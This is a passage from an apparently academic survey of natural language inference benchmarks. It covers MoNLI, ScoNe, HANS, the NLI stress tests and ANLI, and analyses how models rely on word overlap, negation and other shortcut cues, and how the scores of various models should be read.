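That is almost exactly ESIM's accuracy before the swap, 89.8%. The same calculation for Decomposable Attention gives 50.9% where the label changed and about 82% where it didn't, which again matches its accuracy before the swap. So almost all of the fall comes from items whose label changed. If only a tenth of the labels had changed, ESIM would have lost about 7 points instead of 25, even though it had learned the same things. The size of a drop on an edited test set means little unless we know how many labels the edits changed.

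Unseen order did not seem to matter for hypernyms. ESIM scored 69.4% on those items, slightly above its overall accuracy. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues suggested that pre-trained embeddings already contain some information about which of two words is more general. All the accuracies they report for these items are multiples of 1/36, so there may have been as few as 36 items, and a result from so few would be only weak evidence that order has no effect.

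The results with one shared sentence are harder to explain. About 93% of the hypernym swaps there changed the label, and Decomposable Attention still got 78.3% of those right, compared with 55.1% for ESIM. Perhaps a model that just compares aligned words has an advantage when only one word differs. The researchers called ESIM's result anomalous because none of their three factors explains it.

### More general words under negation

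Replacing a word with a more general one usually keeps a sentence true, but negation reverses this. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) gives the example that "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", while "No dogs bark" entails "No puppies bark" but not "No animals bark". Logicians call the position of "dogs" upward monotone in the first sentence and downward monotone in the second. "Few" and "without" also create downward monotone positions.

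Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, built the Monotonicity NLI dataset (MoNLI) to test whether models follow this rule. They took a sentence from SNLI's training set, picked a noun and used WordNet to find a more general or more specific one that also occurs in SNLI. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" became "The three children are not holding flowers". Each pair yields two items, one in each direction. The plants sentence entails the flowers sentence, while the reverse is neutral. Without "not", the labels would be swapped.

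MoNLI controls for several cues. Every sentence appears once as a premise and once as a hypothesis, with a different label each time, so the hypothesis alone doesn't reveal the label. Word overlap doesn't reveal it either, because it is the same in both directions. The replaced word is in the scope of "not" in 1,202 of the 2,678 items. MoNLI also tests hypernyms, which BreakingNLI almost entirely lacks.

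| Accuracy (%) | SNLI | MoNLI, no negation | MoNLI, "not" | SNLI after training on "not" items | MoNLI, "not", after that training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 65.9 | 95.5 |
| Recurrent network | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

BERT, trained only on SNLI, scored 94.4% on the MoNLI items without negation and 2.2% on those with it. If BERT ignored "not" completely, it would get about 6% of the negated items right, because it would fail wherever it succeeds without negation. Together, the two scores are good evidence that BERT can tell which of two words is more general, and that it applied this knowledge as if the "not" were absent. A score near 50% on the negated items would have been much less informative.

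Only 38 examples in SNLI have a negation in both sentences, so a model trained on it has little chance to learn the rule. MNLI has about 18,000 such examples, but adding MNLI to the training data barely changed the results, perhaps because few of those examples depend on how general a word is.

Geiger and colleagues next trained the models on part of the negated items and tested them on the rest, with no replaced words in common. All four scored at least 90%. BERT also kept its accuracy on SNLI, whereas ESIM's fell by 31 points. The models could learn the reversal when they had examples of it, so the original failure was due to the training data. The test was fairly narrow, however, because 152 of its 200 items involved kinds of dogs or buildings. All the new training examples were also negated, so a model could have passed by reversing the relation every time, whether or not "not" was present.

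They then looked inside BERT for a simple procedure that works out which word is more general and reverses the result if "not" is present. While BERT processed one item, they replaced one of its internal vectors with the corresponding vector from another item and checked whether the answer changed as the procedure would predict. They made about seven million such exchanges and found several groups of items within which every exchange had the predicted effect. The largest group had 98 items, far more than chance would produce but a small part of MoNLI. They ran the full search at only one position in the network, so the procedure may hold more widely than these results show.

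### Negation that doesn't reach the word

A model can pass MoNLI by reversing its answer whenever it sees "not". That rule would give the wrong answer for "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", because the cowboy did fall and "horse" is outside the scope of the negation (the words it affects).

*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) expands each of MoNLI's 1,202 negated items into a set of six with different arrangements of negation. In the examples below, slightly shortened, the hypothesis replaces "horse" with "racehorse". The models are DeBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI and two other NLI datasets, the same model trained further on MoNLI, and InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 language model, using the best prompt the researchers tried.

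| Premise | Label | DeBERTa (%) | DeBERTa with MoNLI (%) | InstructGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cowboy fell off a horse | Neutral | 82.0 | 96.2 | 99 |
| The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | Neutral | 86.0 | 87.5 | 97 |
| The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | Neutral | 81.5 | 99.5 | 98 |
| There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | Neutral | 91.0 | 8.9 | 89 |
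| The cowboy did not fall off a horse | Entailment | 5.0 | 100.0 | 69 |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important | Entailment | 5.0 | 100.0 | 43 |

After training on MoNLI, DeBERTa usually kept the right answer when a negation didn't affect the swapped word, so it had learned more than to react to the word "not". But it failed when two negations cancelled out, as if one negation affecting the word were enough to reverse the relation. MoNLI has no double negations, so its test items could not have revealed this failure. After training on ScoNe's examples as well, DeBERTa got every test item right.

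InstructGPT's average of 82% is only 15 points above the 67% scored by a program that ignores negation entirely, which gets four of the six arrangements right. Under a stricter score, which counts a set only if all six answers are right, InstructGPT can have completed at most 43% of the sets. However, when She and colleagues had it finish short stories that depended on the same kind of negation, its endings were coherent 92% to 95% of the time, so part of its trouble was with the form of the NLI question. Other models of that period did worse. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that they generally scored below the baseline on MoNLI and similar datasets, and that larger models were hardly better.

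### Minimal edits by people

Swapping words by rule can only test relations that somebody has listed. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) instead paid crowd workers to revise SNLI pairs. Each worker had to make a given new label correct while changing no more than necessary. For every original pair, workers revised the hypothesis once for each of the other two labels, and did the same with the premise. Three other workers checked each revision, and the researchers dropped about 9% of the data.

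One premise describes an older man with glasses. The hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts it. A worker changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" to create an entailment pair and to "The man wears bifocals" to create a neutral one. In another pair, the hypothesis is that there is an elderly woman in a crowd. Changing "woman" to "person" in the premise was enough to change the label from entailment to neutral.

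| Accuracy (%) | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| BERT, trained on 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| BERT, trained on 1,700 original and 6,600 revised pairs | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| Hypothesis-only network, trained on 500,000 original pairs | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 |

The hypothesis-only network's 15.4% is a matter of arithmetic. It sees the same hypothesis with the original premise and with both revised ones, and it must give the same answer each time. If that answer was right originally, it is wrong for both revisions. If it was wrong originally, it is right for exactly one of the two. With an original accuracy of $a$, the expected accuracy on revised premises is therefore

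$$\frac{1 - a}{2} = \frac{1 - 0.690}{2} = 15.5\%$$

BERT's 54.3% is far above this, so it was using the premise, as RoBERTa did in Srikanth and Rudinger's later experiment. But that score was still 36 points below BERT's accuracy on the original pairs. Cues in the hypothesis probably explain a good part of the difference, because including revised pairs in a training set of the same size raised accuracy on revised premises by 20 points. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because even the model trained on revised pairs did nine points worse on revised premises than on original pairs. This suggests that some revised items are harder or have doubtful labels.

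The revised hypotheses are less well controlled. The hypothesis-only network got 53.2% of them right, so workers had evidently put some of the usual cues back in. When workers edited a hypothesis to turn an entailment into a contradiction, "no" was among the words they inserted most often.

### Training on the edits

A model that scores better on revised pairs may have learned more about inference, or it may only have got used to revised pairs. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested this on MNLI, which has more varied text. They trained RoBERTa on 1,700 original pairs, on those pairs plus their revisions (8,300 in total), or on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Adding the revisions helped, but the combined set was no better than the 8,300 ordinary pairs.

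RoBERTa did worse on one test after training with the revisions than after training on the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. Huang and colleagues suspected that the revisions had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, which is plausible because the workers often inserted "no".

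Repetition may be another reason. Five versions of one pair share most of their words, so the set with revisions contains 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in ordinary data of the same size. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) offers a further explanation. Workers who look for the smallest edit tend to change only a few kinds of feature, though others may also be useful for inference. Because the label changes while those others stay the same, a model can learn to disregard them.

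Such training does help on some tasks. Kaushik and colleagues also revised film reviews, and BERT trained on those did better on Amazon product reviews (85.1%) than BERT trained on the same number of unrevised film reviews (80.0%). For NLI, the edits have been more useful for testing than for training. Gardner's group recommended that experts write the edits, and only for test sets, so that models can't learn the editors' habits.

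### Negation and substitution in current models

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, November 2026) tested two small open models on 155 sets of four MNLI items. Within a set, the premise and the hypothesis each appear with and without a negation. The pair is an entailment if both or neither are negated and a contradiction if only one is. Qwen3-8B labeled 80.2% of the items correctly but got all four right in only 54.8% of the sets. For Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 54.8% and 18.1%. If Qwen's errors had been independent, it would have gotten all four right in about $0.802^4$, or 41%, of the sets. The actual figure was higher because its errors were concentrated in certain sets.

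Both models did much better on artificial sentences. When given three statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked to judge a claim against them, Qwen3-8B was right 98.9% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89.4%. So these models can handle a plain "not", and the ordinary text of MNLI must cause much of the difficulty. Four of five other open models scored below 60% on the artificial tests when the statement and the claim were about different events, where the right answer is that the claim can't be determined. Some of those errors may come from SNLI's convention of treating both sentences as descriptions of the same event.

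Double negation is hard for stronger models too. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on groups of logically related versions of the same question. Without examples in the prompt, its answers were consistent for 50% of the groups with nested negations, compared with 86% for propositional logic. Reasoning before answering helped with nested negations.

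*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested negation outside NLI by pairing questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is not the capital of Spain?". Across the paper's four text-only sources of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer to the negated question about 58% of the time when that answer had been correct for the original, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 45% of the time. Models were more likely to repeat answers they had been more confident in. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may sometimes treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the likelier question. NLI items avoid that problem because negated statements about a scene are ordinary.

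A model can register an edit and still give the same answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, had six open models complete phrases such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right word only 45% to 58% of the time, against more than 91% without the "not". Adding "not" shifted their preference towards the right word in at least 95% of cases, but often by too little to change the answer. When the researchers stopped the later attention layers from drawing on the rest of the prompt, Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated phrases rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. A model that shows what Sanchez Carmona and colleagues called insensitivity may therefore have missed the edit or registered it too weakly. Comparing the model's probabilities before and after the edit, rather than only its labels, can distinguish the two.

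The answer format also affects accuracy. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave Qwen3-4B ten examples and asked it to identify the scope of a negation. It was right 76.0% of the time when it had to copy out the affected words, but only 32.6% when it had to name the last of them. A model that can identify the scope should be able to do both, so at least one of these scores must reflect the format.

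Word frequency is a possible shortcut in word-substitution tests. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, so a model can often detect entailment by checking whether the hypothesis uses the more common word. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) describes this bias in language models and reports a matching pattern in Levy/Holt, an entailment dataset built around verbs and other predicates. When the premise entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis more often has the general word (92 cases to 65), and when it doesn't, the hypothesis more often has the specific one (101 to 56). MoNLI can expose this shortcut because a rule that favors the more common word would do well on the plain items and fail on the negated ones. There seem to be no published MoNLI or ScoNe scores for the strongest models of late 2026, so their accuracy on the negated items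 is unknown.

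## Tests made from sentence templates or written to mislead a model

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for two kinds of test. In the first, they write items on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, so a low score is evidence that a model takes the shortcut. In the second, they collect items that a particular model has already gotten wrong. That model would score zero by design, so its low score is not evidence about it, and low scores from other models are hard to interpret.

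The literature often fails to distinguish the two kinds of test. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in NLI models, defines adversarial evaluation as generating data to fool a target model. It then discusses HANS under that heading, although HANS was designed to test for a shortcut rather than to fool a particular model. Chien and Kalita describe how researchers built BreakingNLI, HANS and a set of "stress tests", but call all three adversarial.

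### Three fallible rules of thumb

BreakingNLI puts one new word into each hypothesis, and BERT handled those words well. A model can also go wrong when the hypothesis contains no new words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI rely on three heuristics, or rules of thumb, each of which often gives the right label. Their test set is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

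| Heuristic | What a model using it assumes | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

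The heuristics are nested, because a complete phrase or clause of the premise is an unbroken run of its words, and any such run contains only words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues kept the groups of items separate by making sure that no hypothesis in the lexical overlap group was an unbroken run of words from its premise, and that none in the subsequence group was a complete phrase or clause.

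They had a good reason to expect these errors. In MNLI's training set, examples that fit the heuristics far outnumber those that contradict them:

| Heuristic | MNLI examples that support it | MNLI examples that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

A model that answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis uses only the premise's words is right on 89% of these examples, and the two narrower heuristics are right on about 95%. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right by learning a second shortcut, that a negation in the premise alone means contradiction. That leaves 128 examples, in a training set of almost 393,000, from which a model could learn that the same words in another order can mean something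 else. One of them pairs "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, repeated the count on nearly the same training set and split it by label. They found complete overlap in 2,139 entailments, 172 contradictions and 69 neutral pairs. Complete overlap is rarer in MNLI than in SNLI (1.6% of entailments versus 8.8%), but in both datasets nearly all the pairs that have it are entailments.

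### Thirty templates

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic. The heuristic gives the right answer on five of them and the wrong answer on the other five. One template for the subsequence heuristic is

$$\text{The } N_1 \; P \; \text{the } N_2 \; V \;\nrightarrow\; \text{The } N_2 \; V$$

where $N$ is a noun, $P$ a preposition and $V$ a verb. Filling it in gives "The lawyer by the actor ran", which doesn't entail "The actor ran". They generated 1,000 items from each of the 30 templates, so HANS has 30,000 items. Half of them are entailments, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. BreakingNLI has no such balance.

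Templates also let the researchers control plausibility, which could otherwise explain a model's answers. If a premise said that a student read a book and the hypothesis said that the book read the student, a model could label the hypothesis as not entailed because it is implausible, without comparing it to the premise. HANS therefore uses nouns and verbs that make sense in any order, such as doctors, lawyers and actors who see or advise each other.

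A model also needs knowledge of particular verbs. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can only learn this from training examples in which a whole clause follows "believed". McCoy and colleagues therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each of the relevant constructions in MNLI's training set.

HANS has just two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction can be hard to tell apart. If the premise is "The judge helped the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor helped the judge", the pair is neutral, since the actor may or may not have helped the judge. But a reader could also take the premise to suggest that the help went only one way, which makes the pair a contradiction. HANS counts either answer as non-entailment, so a model doesn't lose accuracy for not knowing SNLI's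 same-event convention, although it would on BreakingNLI.

### Nearly perfect or nearly always wrong

The first four models tested were Decomposable Attention, ESIM, SPINN and BERT, all trained on MNLI. SPINN combines words into phrases by following the sentence's grammatical structure. The models were nearly always right on examples where the heuristics give the right answer, but most accuracies on the other examples were below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing.

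Chien and Kalita later tested larger models on HANS. The table shows accuracy on the non-entailed items only, averaged over the five templates for each heuristic.

| Accuracy (%) on non-entailed items | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (McCoy and colleagues) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ESIM (McCoy and colleagues) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN (McCoy and colleagues) | 2 | 6 | 10 |
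| BERT base (McCoy and colleagues) | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| BERT base (Chien and Kalita) | 55 | 9 | 23 |
| BERT large (Chien and Kalita) | 83 | 31 | 45 |
| MT-DNN large (Chien and Kalita) | 88 | 31 | 23 |

(Chien and Kalita's own summary gives BERT base 4.9% on the constituent items, but their results for the five templates average 22.9%. The lower figure is probably a copying error, since it is identical to ESIM's score in the neighboring column.)

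As with BERT on MoNLI's negated items, scores near zero are more informative than scores near 50%, which could come from guessing. These models almost always answered "entailment", as a model using the heuristics would.

Confusing sentences can't explain the pattern, because people's errors follow a different one. McCoy and colleagues collected judgments from 95 crowd workers, after excluding another 105 who failed simple control questions. These 95 workers were right only 76% of the time, so HANS is hard for people who read quickly. But they did about equally well on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%). Three linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97%.

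The two BERT base models were fine-tuned on the same dataset, and both scored about 84% on MNLI. On HANS items that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", McCoy's model got 0% right and Chien and Kalita's got 73%. Training runs with similar accuracy on MNLI can evidently differ widely on HANS.

### What the larger BERT learned

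BERT large was 83% accurate overall on the lexical overlap items. It scored at least 92% on four of the five templates but only 29.8% on the passive sentences, such as "The managers were advised by the athlete" paired with "The managers advised the athlete".

Results on the constituent items divide even more sharply. On one template, BERT large correctly answered 98.7% of items like "Unless the professor danced, the student waited", which doesn't entail "The professor danced". When the hypothesis was the main clause of such a sentence, it was always wrong, treating "Unless the bankers called the professor, the lawyers shouted" as entailing "The lawyers shouted". It may have learned that the clause after "if" or "unless" is uncertain and that the main clause is asserted. Treating the main clause as asserted works for "although" but fails for "unless".

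None of Chien and Kalita's models got more than 3% of the disjunction examples right, and BERT large got none. In one such example, "The actor helped the lawyers, or the managers stopped the author" doesn't entail that the actor helped the lawyers, because only one half needs to be true. All the models also did badly on sentences that mislead human readers at first, such as "When the students fought the secretary ran", in which the students did not fight the secretary.

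Model size made a much larger difference here than on BreakingNLI. BERT large scored 22 to 29 points higher than BERT base on each group of non-entailed items, and Chien and Kalita concluded that learning grammatical structure takes more layers. That is plausible, but they compared only one training run of each size, and McCoy's results for BERT base show how much accuracy can differ between runs.

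### The training data's share of the blame

A model can fail HANS because it can't represent who did what to whom, or because training on MNLI didn't teach it to use that information. McCoy and colleagues thought BERT's errors came mainly from the training data. BERT had done well on earlier tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling a subject from an object, and it is unlikely to have lost that ability during fairly brief fine-tuning.

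All the models did very well on HANS after training on MNLI plus 30,000 new items made from the HANS templates, except that Decomposable Attention still failed where word order matters, because it ignores word order. None of the added items were in HANS itself.

Part of this success came from learning the templates. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, BERT handled a few of the missing ones well, including the swaps of subject and object (100%). But it got only 3% right on sentences like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", which does entail that the banker ran. The added data contained other kinds of clauses that aren't entailed, and BERT had apparently learned to treat this kind as not entailed too. The training also helped on comparison sentences from outside HANS, greatly for short sentences and modestly for long ones.

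In the reverse experiment, Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama 2 models on MNLI, then trained them further on artificial data in which every entailment had complete overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on non-entailed overlap items fell towards zero. Together, the two experiments are much stronger evidence than the counts in MNLI, because they show that changing the correlation in the training data changes the models' behavior.

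### HANS scores for prompted models

Later papers usually report a single accuracy for all of HANS, which hides the difference between entailed and non-entailed items. It is possible to recover that difference from the overall accuracy $a$ and the share of items that the model labels entailment, $y$. Because half the items are entailments,

$$\text{accuracy on non-entailed items} = a - y + 0.5$$

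Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, fine-tuned BERT base on MNLI ten times. Its average accuracy on HANS was 52%, and it labeled 94.7% of the items entailment. Together, these figures imply an accuracy of about 7% on the non-entailed items, so the model's answers were far from random even though its overall accuracy was close to chance.

They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o by prompting. It scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS with no examples in the prompt, and 89% and 82% with five. The prompt allowed only "Yes" or "No", so MNLI was presumably scored with two labels, which is easier than the usual three. Always answering "No" would score about 67% on MNLI and 50% on HANS.

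Min and colleagues don't report GPT-4o's accuracy separately for the two halves of HANS, but their other results put bounds on it. GPT-4o got at least 64% of the non-entailed items right, which would be its score if it got every entailed item right. When they added a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o answered "No" on 1,759 more items and its overall accuracy rose to 87%. These changes imply that its accuracy rose by about 11 points on non-entailed items and fell by about one point on entailed items. Without the added representation, it was therefore at most 89% accurate on non-entailed items. A good part of its remaining errors were probably still of the kind that HANS was built to find, but it did far better on non-entailed items than the models of 2019, which failed almost completely.

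HANS is still in use. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) used 300 HANS items in an audit of seven open models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Even if the items were split equally among the templates, each template would have only ten, too few to measure accuracy on a single construction such as disjunction.

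### Adding words that change nothing

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined errors made by the best sentence-encoding model on MNLI at the time. They took 100 errors from each of MNLI's two development sets and sorted them by likely cause. On the matched set, high or low word overlap accounted for 29% of the errors, negation for 13% and missing world knowledge for 12%. They could find no cause for 26%. They then wrote programs to generate many test items for six of these difficulties.

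Three of the tests add a tautology, a statement that is always true. If $T$ is a tautology and $h$ is the hypothesis, then

$$h \wedge T \equiv h$$

so adding it can't change the correct label. For example, one premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history." The hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent" becomes "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true."

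| Stress test | How Naik and colleagues made the items |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis |
| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise |
| Antonymy | Replace a word in an MNLI sentence with its antonym from WordNet |
| Numerical reasoning | Change a number in a sentence from an algebra problem, or add "more than" or "less than" |
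| Spelling errors | Swap or replace a letter in one word of the hypothesis |

Automatic editing can produce wrong labels, so three people checked samples of 100 items. At least two of them agreed with the label on 86% of the antonym items and 91% of the numerical ones. The extra tautologies are odd, but people's labels still matched the gold labels on 91% of the word overlap items and 85% of the length items, about as often as on ordinary MNLI.

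| Accuracy (%) on matched items | MNLI | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Antonymy | Numerical | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model whose errors inspired the tests | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 51.1 |
| Encoder with gated attention | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 68.3 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 58.3 |
| Sum of word vectors | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 60.3 |

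(The numerical test has no separate matched and mismatched versions.)

The antonym results match those on BreakingNLI. Each item is a contradiction between two nearly identical sentences, but the models usually labeled it "entailment". They did better on antonym pairs they had seen in contradictions during training.

Naik and colleagues expected the word "not" in their negation test to push the models towards "contradiction", but errors of that kind did not increase. The models answered "neutral" more often, as they did when the added words contained no negation. In the word overlap test, for instance, wrong "neutral" answers rose from 35% to 86% of InferSent's errors. The negation test therefore measured something other than the effect of negation. Most likely, the extra words lowered the overlap between the sentences, and the models treated them as new information. The name of a test reflects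 only its builder's guess about why models will fail it, and the distribution of wrong answers is a good way to check that guess.

Pre-training helped a great deal with some of these tests and much less with others. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) tested a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. The model scored 90.6% on MNLI, 88.0% with five tautologies in the premise and 86.2% with spelling errors. A single tautology in the hypothesis lowered its score to 67.9%, or 61.9% if the tautology contained "not". This fits the idea that RoBERTa's predictions depended on whether the premise supported everything in the hypothesis, and the premises contained no support for "true is true". Nobody writes sentences like these, so this failure is weaker evidence of a practical problem than the failures on HANS. Training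 on items with one tautology isn't a convincing remedy, since a model that had learned to ignore it still failed with a different one.

Of the six models that Naik and colleagues tried, the one whose errors inspired the stress tests had the highest MNLI score but the lowest score on four of the six tests. That may be a coincidence, or tests built from one model's errors may be unusually hard for that model.

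### Writing against a live model

Nie and colleagues made this selection the basis of their dataset, Adversarial NLI or ANLI. They wanted a test that would stay difficult for longer than SNLI and MNLI had, so they paid crowd workers to write hypotheses that the best current model would get wrong. Each item went through the following steps:

1. A worker receives a premise, usually a passage of several sentences, and a target label.
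2. The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the label, and the model immediately shows the probability it gives to each label.
3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If it is wrong, the worker explains why the hypothesis may have fooled it.
4. Two other people label the pair without relying on the model. If they disagree with each other, a third person decides.
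5. The researchers keep confirmed model errors for the development and test sets. Items that the model got right can go only into the training set.

In one item, the premise is a news report about a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the report, but the model answered "neutral". The person who wrote the hypothesis suspected that the word "believed" made the statement look uncertain.

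After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new data and had workers write against that one.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT large | A group of RoBERTa models | A group of RoBERTa models |
| Its training data | SNLI and MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and round 1 | The same, and round 2 |
| Source of the premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides |
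| Hypotheses that were confirmed errors (%) | 18.3 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Average attempts per premise | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

In the second and third rounds, the program picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit a single model's quirks. The error rate rose slightly in the third round because of the new kinds of text, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell to 6.9%.

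The confirmed error rates give a very different impression of the models from the test scores. Workers who were trying to fool the third-round models succeeded on fewer than one hypothesis in ten, and the test set consists entirely of those successes.

### ANLI scores from 2019 to 2026

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested current models on the unaltered text of ANLI in November 2026, before running experiments in which they deleted words. Their results for OLMo 3, an open model, can be compared with the original scores round by round.

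| Accuracy (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| BERT, with FEVER and ANLI added | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet, with FEVER and ANLI added | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa, with FEVER and ANLI added | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B, prompted (2026) | 63.0 | 50.1 | 47.5 |
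| OLMo 3 32B, prompted (2026) | 74.0 | 61.1 | 56.8 |

(XLNet is another pre-trained network of 2019. The OLMo figures include a correction for the models' general preference for certain answers.)

BERT's score of zero in round 1 was guaranteed, because that test set contains only items that this BERT got wrong. The scores below 33% are more interesting, since guessing would do better. Even BERT scored below chance in rounds 2 and 3, where it was not the model that the writers were trying to fool.

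In 2020, GPT-3 scored little better than chance on ANLI. By November 2026, with no NLI examples in the prompt, Grok 4.7 averaged 77.9% over the three rounds (on 400 items per round), Qwen3.8-27B 75.2% and GPT-4o 71.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however, averaged only 57.7%, slightly above the 2019 RoBERTa model. Grok did better on ANLI than on MNLI (71.8%), perhaps because ANLI's labels, which other people had to confirm, depend less on annotators' conventions.

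A perfect score isn't possible, because some of the labels are out of date. One premise mentions a 1978 version of the film *Toolbox Murders* and a 2004 remake. The hypothesis is that the film is "both 41 years old and 15 years old." The gold label is entailment, which was correct in 2019. In 2026 the films are about 48 and 22 years old, so a model that knows the date should disagree with the label.

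ANLI also has cues of its own. RoBERTa, trained on all the data but given only the hypotheses, scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds, well above the 33% expected by chance, so the workers had left some patterns in the wording. These patterns differed from those in the older datasets, since a hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored no better than chance. In rounds 2 and 3, giving the model trained on all the data the premise as well raised its accuracy by less than three points. Nie and colleagues inferred that the items were too difficult for the models of the time to make use of the premise, which seems right given how much better Qwen and GPT-4o now do.

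### Does ANLI measure the model in the loop?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected to choosing test items because a model gets them wrong. They agreed that datasets such as SNLI and MNLI, both of which Bowman helped create, had become too easy and contained artifacts. But they argued that collecting items a model gets wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test, because a new model can score well on those items either by making fewer errors than the old one or just by making different ones.

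If a test set contains only the errors of model A, then the expected accuracy of another model B on it is

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{A and B both wrong})}{P(\text{A wrong})}$$

B's overall error rate doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose workers write 1,000 hypotheses, and models A, B and C each get 100 of them wrong. B shares 80 of A's errors and C shares 20. On a test made of A's errors, A scores 0%, B scores 20% and C scores 80%, even though all three are equally accurate on the full 1,000. A fourth model that got 150 hypotheses wrong, including 20 of A's errors, would also score 80%.

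Bowman and Dahl worried that this rewards researchers for making models that differ from the original without being better, for example by avoiding the data it was pre-trained on. They also pointed out that the selection removes examples of whatever the model in the loop already handles well, even if the task requires it, so a later model could fail at those things without losing points.

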